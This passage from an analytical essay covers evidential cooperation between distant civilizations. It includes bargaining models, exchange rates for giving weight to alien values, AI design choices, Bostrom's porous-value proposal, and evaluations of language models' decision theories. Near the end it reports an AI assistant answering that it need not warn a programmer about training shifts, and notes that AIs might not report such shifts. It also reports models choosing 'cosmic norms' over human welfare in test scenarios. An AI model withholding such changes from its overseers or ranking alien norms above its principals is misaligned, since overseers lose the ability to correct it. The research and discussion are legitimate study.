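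The same is true of exchange A, exchange B and universal selfishness. The theorem shows that cooperation can be consistent with evidential reasoning, but it doesn't show that agents will cooperate, which deal they will choose, or that the beliefs in the proof are sensible. For example, an AI with those beliefs would have to conclude that cooperation had collapsed across the universe if it gave the music one star fewer than planned.

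### The double decrease

Suppose there are two value systems. Each civilization has one unit of resources, and spending on an aim has square-root returns. Each believes that a share p of civilizations hold the other side's values and the rest hold its own. If all of them give a share x of their resources to the other side's aim, each can expect an average civilization to contribute this much to its own aim:

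(1 − p) × √(1 − x) + p × √x

The first part comes from civilizations that share its values, and the second from those that don't. The total is highest when

x = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

and it is then √(p² + (1 − p)²), compared with 1 − p if there is no deal. The table also shows the results for logarithmic returns, assuming that each civilization has a billion units of resources and that utility is zero at one unit.

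| p | Given away, square-root returns | Gain | Given away, logarithmic returns | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 1% | 0.6% | 10% | 9% |

With square-root returns, a lower p reduces the gains in two ways. When p drops from 1/2 to 1/4, each civilization expects half as many partners, and the share each partner gives falls from 50% to 10%. The help it can expect, p × √x, falls from 0.35 to 0.08. Treutlein, following Stuart Armstrong, calls this a "double decrease". The ratio p/(1 − p) plays the same role as r, so Finnveden's r of 10% corresponds to a p of about 9%.

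Logarithmic returns soften the effect because the first resources spent on an aim are very productive. The best share to give away is then p, and even a small share benefits the other side a lot. Treutlein relates this to Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", in which resources are so abundant that reaching a deal matters far more than getting the larger share.

This gives a rough answer to whether the AI should set aside one star in a thousand for music. If those were the only two value systems, square-root returns would justify doing so once the AI thought about 3% of civilizations wanted music, provided the music lovers had the mirror-image belief about human values. With logarithmic returns, 0.1% would be enough. So the answer depends at least as much on how quickly human values reach diminishing returns as on how common the music lovers are.

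The weight given to alien values also depends on whether the two sides agree about how common each side's values are. In the table, each side thinks its own values are more common, which is natural if it treats its own existence as evidence. Treutlein also considers a case in which everyone agrees that one of the two types makes up three-quarters of civilizations. With square-root returns, under the Nash solution, every civilization of either type spends about 85% of its resources on the majority's aim and 15% on the minority's. The majority gains about 23% and the minority about 55%. When each side believes that it is the three-quarters majority, both gain only 5%.

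### No agreed fallback

The Nash solution depends on what would happen without a deal. In evidential cooperation nobody negotiates, so it isn't obvious what that fallback should be. The simplest assumption is that everyone would serve their own values.

Another candidate is the threat point, where each side picks its fallback behavior to improve its bargaining position. In one of Treutlein's examples, both sides get 3 if they serve themselves, and with that as the fallback, the Nash solution gives each of them 4. But one side can threaten to give up 1 unit to make the other lose 6. With the threat as the fallback, the side making it gets 4.75 and its victim gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if both sides served themselves. This deal is still a dependency equilibrium, so requiring a dependency equilibrium doesn't rule out extortion.

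Treutlein thinks threats should matter less in evidential cooperation, where nobody makes any, than in ordinary bargaining. He also thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to threats anyway. But he doesn't consider the question settled. It is important for a human-aligned AI because human values are easy to threaten.

### Groups that would do better alone

A deal can also fail because some of its members would do better without the rest. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a 2018 post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, discussed the problem informally, and Treutlein gives this example:

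| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No deal** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Nash solution for all three** | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 |
| **Players 1 and 2 cooperate alone** | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Players 1 and 2 can help each other while giving up little, and both can do a lot for player 3. Player 3 would have to give up 3 units to provide each of them with half a unit. Under the Nash solution, player 3 contributes nothing and still gets the most, so the other two have a reason to leave.

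Cooperation within a group can also hurt outsiders. In another example, players 1 and 2 get 5 each without a deal, and player 3 gets 15 because the others' private aims happen to benefit him. If players 1 and 2 instead pursue a shared aim, they get 8 each and player 3 falls to 5. Every possible deal leaves either player 1 or 2 worse off than if the two cooperated alone, or player 3 worse off than if no one cooperated.

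Treutlein proves that if values add up across places and outsiders don't make threats, there is always a deal that no group would want to leave. But such a deal may leave someone worse off than if everyone had been selfish, as happens to player 3. Treutlein takes this as a strong argument against using universal selfishness as the fallback. He suggests that each player's fallback should instead be what it could get by serving itself after the others had formed whatever efficient groups were worst for it. How to choose among stable deals in general is still an open problem.

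Requiring stability also conflicts with Oesterheld's view that cooperation requires no reciprocity. If civilizations form only groups that no members would want to leave, those that can't help anyone may get no weight at all. Oesterheld warns that those who exclude others should expect to be excluded, but this gives players 1 and 2 no reason to include player 3, because they know that nobody stronger exists. An AI that doesn't know its position has more reason to keep player 3 in the deal, because it may be player 3.

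## What would change in the use of resources

The bargaining rules assume that the AI knows what each partner wants. Often it would know much less, and would still have to decide whether to help distant civilizations in general when this would somewhat hinder human aims. To decide, it needs an exchange rate that states how much a benefit to a randomly chosen civilization is worth by human values. In 2023, Finnveden built a simple model that gives this rate both with and without acausal cooperation.

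### Deriving the exchange rate

In the model, an agent can benefit its own values by x units or benefit a random civilization's values by 1 unit. Two numbers describe each of the N civilizations:

- v, the overlap, is how much the agent cares about a benefit to that civilization's values, as a fraction of how much it cares about an equal benefit to its own. It lies between 0 and 1.
- c, the influence, is the probability that the civilization's choice matches the agent's because the two are linked. Otherwise it chooses independently. This influence is purely evidential.

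Suppose an agent can use the same resources to produce either x units of value by its own standards or 1 unit by the standards of a random civilization. Let f be the average overlap between the agent's values and those of other civilizations. Without cooperation, the 1 unit is worth f to the agent, so it should serve its own values if x is greater than f.

With cooperation, the agent also counts what its choice indicates about everyone else. If it serves itself, each civilization has an extra probability c of doing the same, which the agent values at xv. If it helps a random civilization, each has an extra probability c of helping at random too, which the agent values at f. Adding these up over all civilizations, it should serve itself only if

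x > f × Σc / Σcv

The right-hand side is the new exchange rate. Let a be the agent's average influence weighted by overlap (Σcv / Σv), and b its average influence weighted by lack of overlap (Σc(1 − v) / Σ(1 − v)). The rate is then

f + (b/a) × (1 − f)

Suppose there are a million civilizations, of which 180,000 share the agent's values completely and 820,000 don't share them at all. The agent's influence is 3% on each civilization that shares its values and 1% on each of the others. If it serves itself, it should expect 5,400 more like-minded civilizations to serve themselves, which is worth 5,400x to it. It should also expect 8,200 more of the others to do so, which is worth nothing to it. If it helps at random, it should expect 13,600 more civilizations to help at random. Each has an 18% chance of picking a civilization with the agent's values, so their help is worth 2,448 units. The two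 options are equally good when x is 2,448/5,400, or about 0.45.

Of this 0.45, the overlap accounts for 0.18 and cooperation for the other 0.27. If the music lovers' aims don't overlap with human aims at all, roughly 0.27 would remain. The AI should then give them a star if the star would do about four times as much good by their values as by human ones, provided they cooperate too and the two scales are comparable.

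### Guesses for the inputs

The 18% and the 3-to-1 ratio are Finnveden's illustrative numbers. He thinks there is a one-third chance he will end up with fairly simple values, such as wanting as much pleasure as possible, and guesses that a third of evolved civilizations would then want the same thing. Otherwise his values will be complicated products of human history, and he would care about benefits to other civilizations 10% as much as about benefits to his own. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives an f of about 18%. *The convergent path to the stars* suggests that competition and selection narrow the range of values among those who shape space-faring civilizations, which could make f higher.

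Finnveden feels "pretty clueless" about b/a, which plays the same role as r, and picks one-third. This number is subject to all the doubts about whether our choices are evidence about agents with other values. If b/a were one-hundredth, the rate would be 0.19 instead of 0.45, and cooperation would hardly matter.

With his numbers, cooperation makes a benefit to a random civilization about 2.5 times as valuable as before. He calls the inputs terrible and suspects that more thought would lead him to a factor between 1.5 and 10. An f of 18% with a b/a of one-tenth gives about 1.5. But no b/a below 1 can give 10 with that f, because even equal influence on everyone only raises the rate from 0.18 to 1, a factor of 5.6. A factor of 10 requires less initial overlap, such as an f of 5% with a b/a of one-half.

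Finnveden built the model to evaluate work that would make misaligned AIs treat distant civilizations better. A human-aligned AI deciding how to use a galaxy faces the same kind of choice, but the model's inputs could differ. Its b/a might be higher than ours if AIs built by different species reason alike. The model also assumes that other civilizations face similar choices and can help others about as efficiently, which Finnveden calls "a bit shaky". If the AI had an unusually good opportunity to help others, its choice might be only weak evidence about what it would get back.

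Civilizations with purely local values drop out of the model, so "a random civilization" here means one that cares about distant places.

### Why it matters most to the indifferent

Cooperation adds (b/a) × (1 − f) to the exchange rate, and this shrinks as f grows. With b/a at one-third:

| Overlap without cooperation (f) | Exchange rate with cooperation | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.34 | 34 times |
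| 18% | 0.45 | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 0.93 | 1.04 times |

Someone who cares about aliens' aims almost as much as their own has little reason to change how they use resources, because they already want to do most of what a cooperator would do. If someone barely cares about those aims, nearly all the weight they give them comes from cooperation.

The people in the original case don't care whether aliens get what they want, but their f needn't be zero, since aliens may happen to want some of what these people want. An AI aligned with such people might therefore start closer to the second row than to the first.

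### When human aims need fewer stars

How much the AI would actually give away depends on how quickly extra stars lose their value for human aims. Suppose that a star spent on other civilizations' aims always gives them 1 unit of benefit. That is plausible if the AI can spread its help over many civilizations, so that none of them runs into diminishing returns. The table compares the share of the galaxy that the AI keeps for human aims at the two exchange rates, with the square-root and logarithmic cases set so that it starts by keeping half:

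| What stars are worth by human values | Share kept at a rate of 0.18 | Share kept at a rate of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 units each | 100% | 0% |
| Square-root returns | 50% | 8% |
| Logarithmic returns | 50% | 20% |
| Nothing after the first 1% of stars | 1% | 1% |
| Humans always want half | 50% | 50% |

If every star is worth the same to humans, the AI either keeps all of them or gives all of them away, so a modest change in the rate can reverse the decision. If humans run out of uses for stars, any positive rate is enough for the AI to give the rest away. Cooperation would then matter only if humans cared nothing for what aliens would do with the surplus. In that case, it would be the AI's only reason not to leave those stars idle, and humans would lose nothing if the AI gave them away.

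Forethought doubts that many stars would be left over. People will be extremely rich after superintelligent AI arrives, so they will quickly satisfy any desires with diminishing returns. If they also have desires without diminishing returns, they will spend most of their wealth on those. For example, someone who wants as many happy lives as possible can always use another galaxy to support more of them.

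The last row describes how people often behave today. Forethought notes that when donors learn that some charities do vastly more good per dollar than others, they very rarely move money from their own consumption to charity. They spend a fixed share on each kind of goal, however much that share achieves. Cooperation in effect lets the same resources do more to help others, so it wouldn't change how much these people give.

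The AI would also have to choose between building things for one civilization at a time and pursuing aims that humans and many other civilizations share. Suppose humans value a star devoted to distinctively human culture a thousand times as much as a star devoted to happy lives of a kind that many civilizations want. In Forethought's analysis, the AI should still choose the happy lives if, among agents whose decisions are correlated with its own, those who want the happy lives outnumber those who want human culture by more than a thousand to one, after weighting each agent by the strength of the correlation. Forethought thinks the ratio could be enormous but is internally divided on its size, because of disagreement about how closely agents' values are correlated with their ways of making decisions.

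A widely shared aim can also be bad. Forethought's examples are punishing wrongdoers excessively and leaving vast regions of space as nature preserves. If humans disliked such projects or got nothing from them, they might prefer that everyone use their resources for their own aims.

### Aliens it meets

Some civilizations may be close enough for the AI to reach. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) models civilizations that expand at close to the speed of light. It finds that someone who wants total welfare to be high and follows a non-causal decision theory should plan for about 40 of them in a region as large as the one we can affect. This is partly because the agent's decision has more effect if more copies of the agent make it, as in Oesterheld's argument for planning on a large universe. Someone who wants average welfare to be high should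 instead plan for no such civilizations in the region, unless they expect trade with those civilizations to be very profitable.

An AI that meets a strong neighbor has ordinary reasons to behave well, since the neighbor can trade or retaliate. The cooperative weight would make more difference to how it treats weak neighbors. Suppose it finds a young civilization around a useful star. Taking the star would mean a gain of 3 units by human values and a loss of 10 units by the inhabitants' values, and the AI knows nothing else about what they want. At a rate of 0.18, their loss counts as 1.8 units, which is less than the gain, so the AI takes the star. At 0.45, it counts as 4.5 units and the AI leaves them alone.

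The example treats the inhabitants as a random civilization with values that concern the whole universe. If they care only about their home, the AI would have to rely on the separate argument for sparing weaker neighbors.

Between equals, the main question is whether to fight. In one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's toy models, all expanding civilizations fight over the region they could reach, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to its territory. The winner gets only the territory it could have reached alone, and the losers get nothing. All of them lose resources on average, so they would all prefer an agreement. In another toy model, a civilization looks for trades that produce more by its own values than the resources it hands over. Under one assumption about the terms available, it finds such trades in 37% of the territory that other civilizations control, and in 14% it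 gets back at least twice what it hands over. The assumption illustrates how trade affects the calculation, and nobody knows what terms real aliens would offer.

None of this is urgent. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that a civilization expanding from Earth would most likely not see another for hundreds of millions of years.

### Suffering and other shared dislikes

The aims that most civilizations share include avoiding certain outcomes. In an example from Finnveden, ten times as many agents share your view of suffering as share your view of a good future, which makes reducing suffering five times as valuable. He weights agents by their power, so many weak civilizations might add little.

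If the AI could use a planet either to create 3 more units of what humans consider a good life or to prevent 1 unit of suffering, it would ordinarily choose the first. With the factor of 5, it should choose the second. But if the agents who share its view of suffering were less than a tenth as correlated with the AI as those who share its idea of a good future, the factor would be below 1 and the argument would favor creating the good life.

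A galaxy run for humans would presumably contain little suffering, so counting distant civilizations' dislikes would matter mainly in borderline cases. For example, humans might want realistic simulations of their own history, including its wars, or might accept some hardship for the sake of adventure. An AI that counted those dislikes would allow less of this than one that considered only human values. Finnveden says he has thought about this implication less than any of the others he lists, and it applies only to people whose idea of a bad future is much simpler than their idea of a good one.

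### Space that others would settle

If humans don't settle a galaxy, aliens may do so later. The more weight the aliens' aims get, the less is lost if they settle it instead. Finnveden uses this point to ask how much it matters whether humanity survives disasters other than an AI takeover.

He estimated earlier that only about a third of the space humans could reach before any aliens would stay empty without us. Intelligence might also evolve again on Earth, which he thinks is fairly likely because it has increased quickly in recent evolution compared with the time Earth has left. If there is a one-third chance that it doesn't, about ⅓ × ⅓, or roughly 10%, of that space would stay empty.

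Let w be the weight on aliens' aims. The value of humans getting the space, compared with its value if aliens counted for nothing, is then 1 − w × (the share that others would settle):

| Weight on the others' aims (w) | Others settle two-thirds | Others settle 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.18 | 88% | 84% |
| 0.45 | 70% | 59% |
| 1 | 33% | 10% |

So even if cooperation took someone from complete indifference to caring about aliens' aims as much as their own, preventing extinction would become at most ten times less valuable. Finnveden expects the weight to be no more than half, so he considers the effect minor. The table applies the same weight to a new species on Earth, which might have more in common with us than aliens do.

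In return for giving slightly less priority to preventing extinction, we would expect distant aliens to do the same. Some of them will die out as a result, and neighbors who share our values will settle part of their space. Even the aliens who die out might have made a good bet. Finnveden imagines a shift in priorities that lowers the risk of an AI takeover by 0.1% and raises the risk of other extinction by 0.1001%. The extra 0.0001% risk could be worth accepting to leave space empty rather than under the control of a misaligned AI.

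*Other civilizations would recover 84% of our cosmic resources* updates the estimate of how much space others would take. Its cautious figure, 64%, comes from Finnveden's earlier work, and its best guess, 84%, comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk's model. Neither figure includes the chance that intelligence evolves again on Earth. If many stars burn out before the others arrive, the 84% falls to about 79%. Both figures assume that our choices are evidence about the choices of at least our exact copies, and the estimate of 40 neighbors rests on the same kind of assumption. For a causal decision theorist, the share would probably be below 50%, and perhaps below 1%.

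People also disagree about whether aliens would come and whether they would use the space well. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes an exchange in which William MacAskill, who helped develop the evidentialist's wager, says one could reasonably believe that aliens have a 90% chance of settling our space and that their civilizations would be about as valuable as ours. Ord replied that we are more likely to be alone in the region we can affect. Others it quotes suggest that humans are unusually compassionate compared with other animals, so aliens might do worse. Aliens might also do less harm than we would, since minds modeled on ours could be more capable of what we would recognize as suffering.

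An AI that already controls the Milky Way faces little risk of extinction, but it has a similar choice to make at the edge of its territory. It gains a star's full value by taking one that nobody else would ever reach, but if aliens would otherwise take the star, it gains only 1 − 0.18 = 0.82 of that value without cooperation and 0.55 with it. The AI should therefore send its ships to the uncontested stars first. If racing the aliens to a contested star would use up 60% of the star's full value, the race is worthwhile only without cooperation.

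### If human values are mostly local

All these results depend on humans caring about distant places. If humans care only about their own galaxy, the AI has no cooperative reason to help unreachable civilizations. It also has little reason to race aliens to other galaxies, except to secure supplies or keep dangerous neighbors away.

The mixed case, in which human values are partly local and partly about the whole universe, is more likely and harder to settle. Suppose losing a star is a loss of 1 unit under the local part, and using a star anywhere for a widely shared aim is worth a ten-thousandth of a unit under the universal part. If giving up the star makes each of 100 million civilizations one percentage point more likely to give up a similar one, the AI should expect a million more stars to serve that aim, worth 100 units in total. The local loss is still only 1 unit, because humans with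 local values don't mind if people like them in other galaxies lose stars too. So if the AI adds the two parts together, values that are almost entirely local can support cooperation very strongly. Forethought makes a similar point about people who mostly want things for themselves. None of their correlated agents share those wants, so even a slight concern for a widely shared aim may be enough to favor cooperation.

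A more modest reply in the comments on *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* accepts that the argument has limited practical relevance for people who care only a little about what lies beyond our reach. That view fits better if each of the two parts of human values gets its own share of the resources, instead of the two being added together. If the universe-wide part gets 1% of the galaxy, the AI can give at most that 1% to distant civilizations, however many of them cooperate. For people with mixed values, Finnveden suggests treating the argument this way, as advice about what to bargain for on behalf of the universe-wide part. He considers mixed values more realistic for most humans than purely universe-wide ones, though he hasn't worked out whether they make cooperation with other agents harder.

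## Whether to build the weight into an AI or let the AI derive it

These calculations assume an AI that already gives alien values some cooperative weight. Its builders could write that weight into its goals, or they could give it only human values, make sure it reasons well about decisions, and let it work out whether cooperating with aliens serves those values. Oesterheld discusses both designs and is more hopeful about the second.

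### A compromise written into the goals

A crude way to build in the weight is to give the AI an ethical theory that resembles the compromise, such as preference utilitarianism applied to the whole universe. Preference utilitarianism says that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. But some versions count every being with preferences, whether or not it cooperates, so the preferences of countless simple minds might outweigh everything else. Most preference utilitarians would also give a beggar's preferences the same weight as a billionaire's, while parties to a compromise usually get weight in proportion to their power.

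A more exact method gives the AI a pointer to the compromise utility function. The AI would look for cooperators in its model of the universe, work out what each wants for distant places, and pursue the weighted sum of those preferences. Its builders wouldn't need to know what any alien wants. Oesterheld thinks this pointer would be roughly as hard to specify as one to human values, since in both cases the AI must pick out a class of agents, extract their goals and combine them. He tentatively guesses that cooperators are easier to pick out than humans because they can be described more briefly. He doesn't expect most people to accept such an AI.

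If the argument for cooperation is wrong, this design gives resources away and humans get nothing in return. The AI wants the music in the same way that it wants what humans want, so it would keep devoting stars to the music even if it saw proof that evidence about distant choices is no reason to act. A pointer does protect against the mistake of assuming that cooperators exist. If the AI finds none, it has no alien values to add up, whereas an AI with a fixed list of alien aims would keep serving them.

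### A compromise the AI finds for itself

An AI with only human values gives up a star when it concludes that doing so correlates with a better result by those values. It can stop if it later finds a flaw in the argument for cooperating or learns that nobody else exists. It can also correct its builders' mistakes about who the cooperators are and how much weight each should get.

An AI left to derive the weight might never cooperate even though it should. If it follows causal decision theory (CDT), it would keep every star, and if the argument is right, humans would lose the gains from cooperation. Builders may not choose a decision theory explicitly, because it can emerge from other design choices, so Oesterheld wants research on which design choices lead to which decision theories. The AI could also fail to cooperate because it can't infer the existence of places it will never observe,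 because the idea never occurs to it, or because its builders gave it only their values about their own surroundings. Oesterheld thinks these causes would be harder to influence than the AI's decision theory.

Which design is better depends on the probability p that the argument is right and the probability q that an AI with human values would accept it if it is right. Suppose that cooperating uses up 10 units of value for humans and brings them 30 if the argument is right, but nothing if it is wrong. Assume also that an AI left to decide never cooperates when the argument is wrong. Building in the weight then has an expected value of 30p − 10, and letting the AI decide has an expected value of 20pq. If q is 90%, building in the weight is better only when p is above 5/6. If q is 50%, p has to be above 1/2. So builders should write in the weight only if they trust the argument and doubt that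 their AI would recognize it. Few people have grounds for that much trust, given how divided philosophers are about EDT.

An AI with only human values that follows EDT could lose its reason to cooperate through research, because that reason weakens as it learns what aliens decide. An AI with a built-in weight could study aliens without this risk, since its motive doesn't depend on what its choices are evidence of. An AI with only human values would need to be updateless to get the same protection. It could still stop giving weight to alien values if it discovered that the universe was otherwise empty, because there would be no other party to the bargain.

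### Why the AI still needs human values

If every AI with a good decision theory ends up pursuing the same compromise, what its builders want might not seem to matter. An AI that started out wanting paperclips would join the compromise too, and then act the same way as one that started out with human values.

Oesterheld replies that an AI's original values affect the compromise. Suppose m equally powerful civilizations each build one AI. Without cooperation, loading human values determines what one AI does. With cooperation, human values make up 1/m of the compromise that all m AIs pursue, so their total influence is still m × 1/m, or one AI's worth. If humans fail to load their values and build a paperclip AI instead, human values lose that 1/m share in all m AIs.

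Cooperation can even increase the loss from failing to load human values into an AI. In the earlier example with 1,000 value systems, square-root returns and equally strong correlations, cooperation gave each value system about 32 times as much as it would get alone, so the loss would also be about 32 times as large.

Oesterheld isn't certain of this reply. Someone who already accepts the compromise might think that loading human values into an AI only moves power from one cooperator to another. He thinks this intuition might guide future research but isn't a reason to change priorities now.

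### What wiser humans would want

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should do what humans would want if they were wiser, for example if they knew more and had thought longer. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. An AI built this way would consult only humans, so aliens would get weight only if the idealized humans accepted the argument for cooperation. The music lovers could then get a star without having any say. But an AI with a pointer to cooperators' values would consult the aliens directly.

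Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, thinks extrapolated volition may already achieve anything worthwhile that giving alien AIs influence over ours would achieve. But he also mentions a contractarian reason to share influence with other AIs, which is that it might be a nice thing to do for its own sake, and he isn't sure extrapolated volition would fully satisfy that reason. It presumably wouldn't if humans had thought it over and didn't care about aliens, and then only the cooperative reason would remain.

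If an AI is instructed to imagine humans who know more, its conclusion could depend on which facts it gives them, unless they are updateless. If the idealized humans know what distant civilizations decide, their own choice is no longer evidence about those decisions, and an evidentialist among them would keep the star. Humans who were just as wise but knew less about aliens might give it away.

It also matters whose decision theory the AI uses. If it takes its goals from idealized humans but follows EDT, while those humans would follow CDT, it would give away stars on their behalf that they would consider wasted. An AI that also took its decision theory from them would avoid this mismatch, but it would repeat any mistake they still made about decision theory.

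### Value porosity as a fallback

Bostrom doubts that anyone will know how to program extrapolated volition in time, so he proposes a simpler fallback, which he calls a Hail Mary. If humans can't specify good values, they could build an AI that defers to alien AIs, some of which may have values close to ours. In one version, our AI would work out what alien AIs would tell it to do if they received a message describing its situation. But programmers would have to specify what counts as an alien AI and how to pose a hypothetical question to one.

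His newer idea is to give the AI a "porous" value, which concerns a huge volume of space but takes up hardly any of the resources there. For example, the AI might want every region the size of our observable universe to contain a "cookie", a small object such as a particular one-megabyte file. It can't put cookies in places it will never reach, but alien AIs there can make them with very few resources. In an acausal trade, they would make cookies in exchange for some influence over what our AI does. Aliens who cared about humans could use that influence to have it look after the people on Earth, whom they know too little about to help in any other way.

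The cookie has to be easy for a superintelligence to guess but hard for a civilization like ours to find, since our AI needs partners that can trade. The guess needn't be exact, because a superintelligence could make a septillion different files if each took no more resources to make than a floppy disk.

Builders could combine a porous value with their main attempt at good values. Let U₁ measure how well things go by the values they tried to load, and let U₂ be the fraction of alien AIs that have built a cookie. When U₁ is positive, and leaving out a very small extra term, the AI maximizes

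U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂)

where γ sets how much the cookies matter. Suppose the attempt fails and the AI wants only paperclips. It controls 10¹¹ galaxies, γ is 0.1, and no alien AI would build a cookie without a trade. If 1% of them do so, the AI's utility rises by a factor of 1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.001. It should therefore be willing to give up about a thousandth of its galaxies, or 100 million. Suppose the aliens capture only 1% of that, only 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and those values have only 1% of the influence within that group. Humans would still get 100 galaxies. Bostrom gives the figure as 1,000, because he starts from a billion galaxies, ten times what his formula implies.

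This insurance could use a lot of resources if the main attempt succeeds. With γ at 0.1, an AI with exactly the right values would give up as much as 1/11 of its resources to get every alien AI to build a cookie, though the files are worth nothing to humans. If trade with aliens turns out to be impossible, nothing the AI does affects U₂, so a porous value gives it no reason to sacrifice anything. But in that case, if the AI wanted paperclips, the people on Earth would get no help.

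Small details in how U₂ is defined can change how the AI treats aliens. If U₂ were the fraction of regions with a cookie, and only one region in 10²⁰⁰ contained a superintelligence, all the aliens together could hardly change U₂, so the AI would ignore them. Counting the fraction of alien AIs instead avoids this, but it might encourage aliens to copy their AIs to gain influence, so Bostrom would want a way to count only AIs that arose independently.

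Finnveden points out that a misaligned AI might spare humans even if it had no porous value. If the AI accepted the argument for evidential cooperation, it might give us a utopia the size of a solar system. But some distant cooperators would have to value the survival of civilizations like ours more than the other things those resources could provide.

### Thinking about it too soon

An AI that can derive the compromise may do so before it is ready. Finnveden worries that agents racing to commit first might commit unwisely. A more capable successor might be unable to undo what an early AI did. Writing fixed weights into an AI carries a similar risk, because its builders would be making the commitment themselves.

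The AI could also lose its evidential reasons to cooperate by learning too much too early, even through research for other purposes. Finnveden writes that no formalized decision theory is immune to harm from information. Oesterheld warns that even research into whether a compromise would benefit us can do harm if we haven't committed ourselves beforehand.

These two dangers call for opposite precautions. Waiting helps an AI avoid rash commitments, but it should become updateless before it learns much if it is to keep its evidential reasons to cooperate. Finnveden suggests that it might be good to keep early AIs from thinking about the subject until they and we are more competent. This would deal with both dangers if the AIs also avoided predicting in detail what aliens decide. The delay would probably do little harm in the case of the music, since nobody needs to allocate distant stars soon.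 It could do more harm if other agents use the time to commit first.

### What language models think about decision theory

Keeping AIs away from the subject may already be difficult. According to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, two recent language models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each stated a preference for functional decision theory (FDT) in all 100 trials. If future AIs act on that preference, they may give aliens less weight than followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) would, because FDT has no worked-out way to handle weak correlations.

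In 2024, Oesterheld and others published a set of questions for testing LLMs on Newcomb-like problems. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* summarizes the main finding, which is that models that were more capable, both in general and at decision theory, were more likely to take one box. The questions have since grown into a benchmark called DTBench, which by Epoch AI's count has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. Developers now run such tests too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a decision theory evaluation in its alignment assessment. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* quotes an earlier Anthropic finding, from tests of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models had attitudes more favorable to EDT.

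A model can get a high EDT score without following EDT, since FDT often recommends the same answer. Emery Cooper looked at the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. Excluding some that measure attitudes poorly, there were 17, and EDT and FDT agree on 13 of them. So when Opus 4.7 departed from EDT, it usually departed from FDT too. In one case resembling the smoking lesion, it chose the equivalent of not smoking, though FDT recommends smoking, and so does EDT if the tickle defence works.

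Training can change which decision theory an AI agrees with. After researchers trained Kimi K2.6 in situations like a prisoner's dilemma with a copy, 24 of its answers on DTBench moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Builders who want an AI to derive the compromise for itself would have to watch for such shifts, and an AI assistant might not report them. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reproduces a question about a programmer whose training method will make an AI agent behave more as CDT recommends. Opus 4.7 was asked four times whether the programmer's AI assistant must warn her, and it answered "No" each time. These answers don't show that it favored CDT, because someone who prefers EDT could also think a warning is optional.

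Stated attitudes may not predict behavior. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma, ten times at each level of stated similarity. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of games at 80% similarity, but in none at higher levels.

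The models' written reasoning suggests that they mostly cooperated for their own benefit. They regularly cited their own payoff and rarely the total for both players, as we would expect from cooperative weight without direct moral concern. But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, and models that judged similarity by reading another model's reasoning consistently rated it as high. An AI that overrated its similarity to aliens in this way would overestimate its correlation with them and give away too much. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve with more than two players, and acausal cooperation across the universe would involve a great many.

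### Tests of attitudes to cosmic norms

*ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026) tested whether written instructions can make models defer to cosmic norms, the rules that Bostrom's cosmic host might set. The experiment started from 37 principles modeled on an early version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Six simulated delegates proposed changes to each principle. The project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, lists them as a Kantian, a consequentialist, a contractualist, a virtue ethicist, a follower of the Kyoto School of Japanese philosophy, and a representative of the cosmic host. A final step merged their proposals into two constitutions, one assuming a 10% chance that the host exists and the other a 90% chance.

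Models then faced 30 scenarios drawn from science fiction, fantasy and myth, usually three times each. In each scenario they chose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following cosmic norms. Without a constitution, Gemini 3 Pro chose cosmic norms 18% of the time and Claude Opus models 3% to 7%. With the 90% constitution, Gemini's share rose by 17 percentage points, but with the 10% constitution it fell by 15. The Claude models responded to the 90% constitution in different ways:

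| Change in percentage points | Human welfare | Less suffering | Cosmic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | −18 | +15 | +4 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | −14 | +5 | +10 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | −3 | 0 | +3 |

With 30 scenarios and three runs, 3 points is about three answers out of 90, so Opus 4.6 may not have changed. GPT-5.1 chose cosmic norms less often than before.

Another, shorter constitution left out aliens, simulations and human welfare, and kept only the idea of choosing policies as if for many similar agents. It moved Gemini 3 Pro by 25 points, more than the 90% constitution had. This suggests that Gemini was responding to the decision theory and not just to mentions of aliens. But the 90% constitution also included an instruction to put preventing severe suffering first, which the shorter one lacked, and this could explain part of the difference. Nobody has yet tried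 a scrambled constitution of similar length, which would show whether the reasoning matters at all.

The 90% constitution also changed answers to the attitude questions from the 2024 dataset. Gemini 3 Pro moved 29 points toward evidential decision theory (EDT), Claude Opus 4.5 moved 12 and GPT-5.1 moved 6. Opus 4.5 hardly changed its view of cosmic norms, though. A human-aligned AI could likewise accept EDT while hardly changing its view of those norms if it doubted that it knew what distant agents want.

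In one scenario, following cosmic norms meant tolerating the suffering of trillions of simulated beings. Several models chose to tolerate it when given no constitution, but chose to prevent it after reading the 90% version of the constitution. A variant of Qwen 3 that reasons before answering argued that if similar agents everywhere tolerated such suffering, they would destroy the basis for cooperation. The variant without this step kept choosing cosmic norms.

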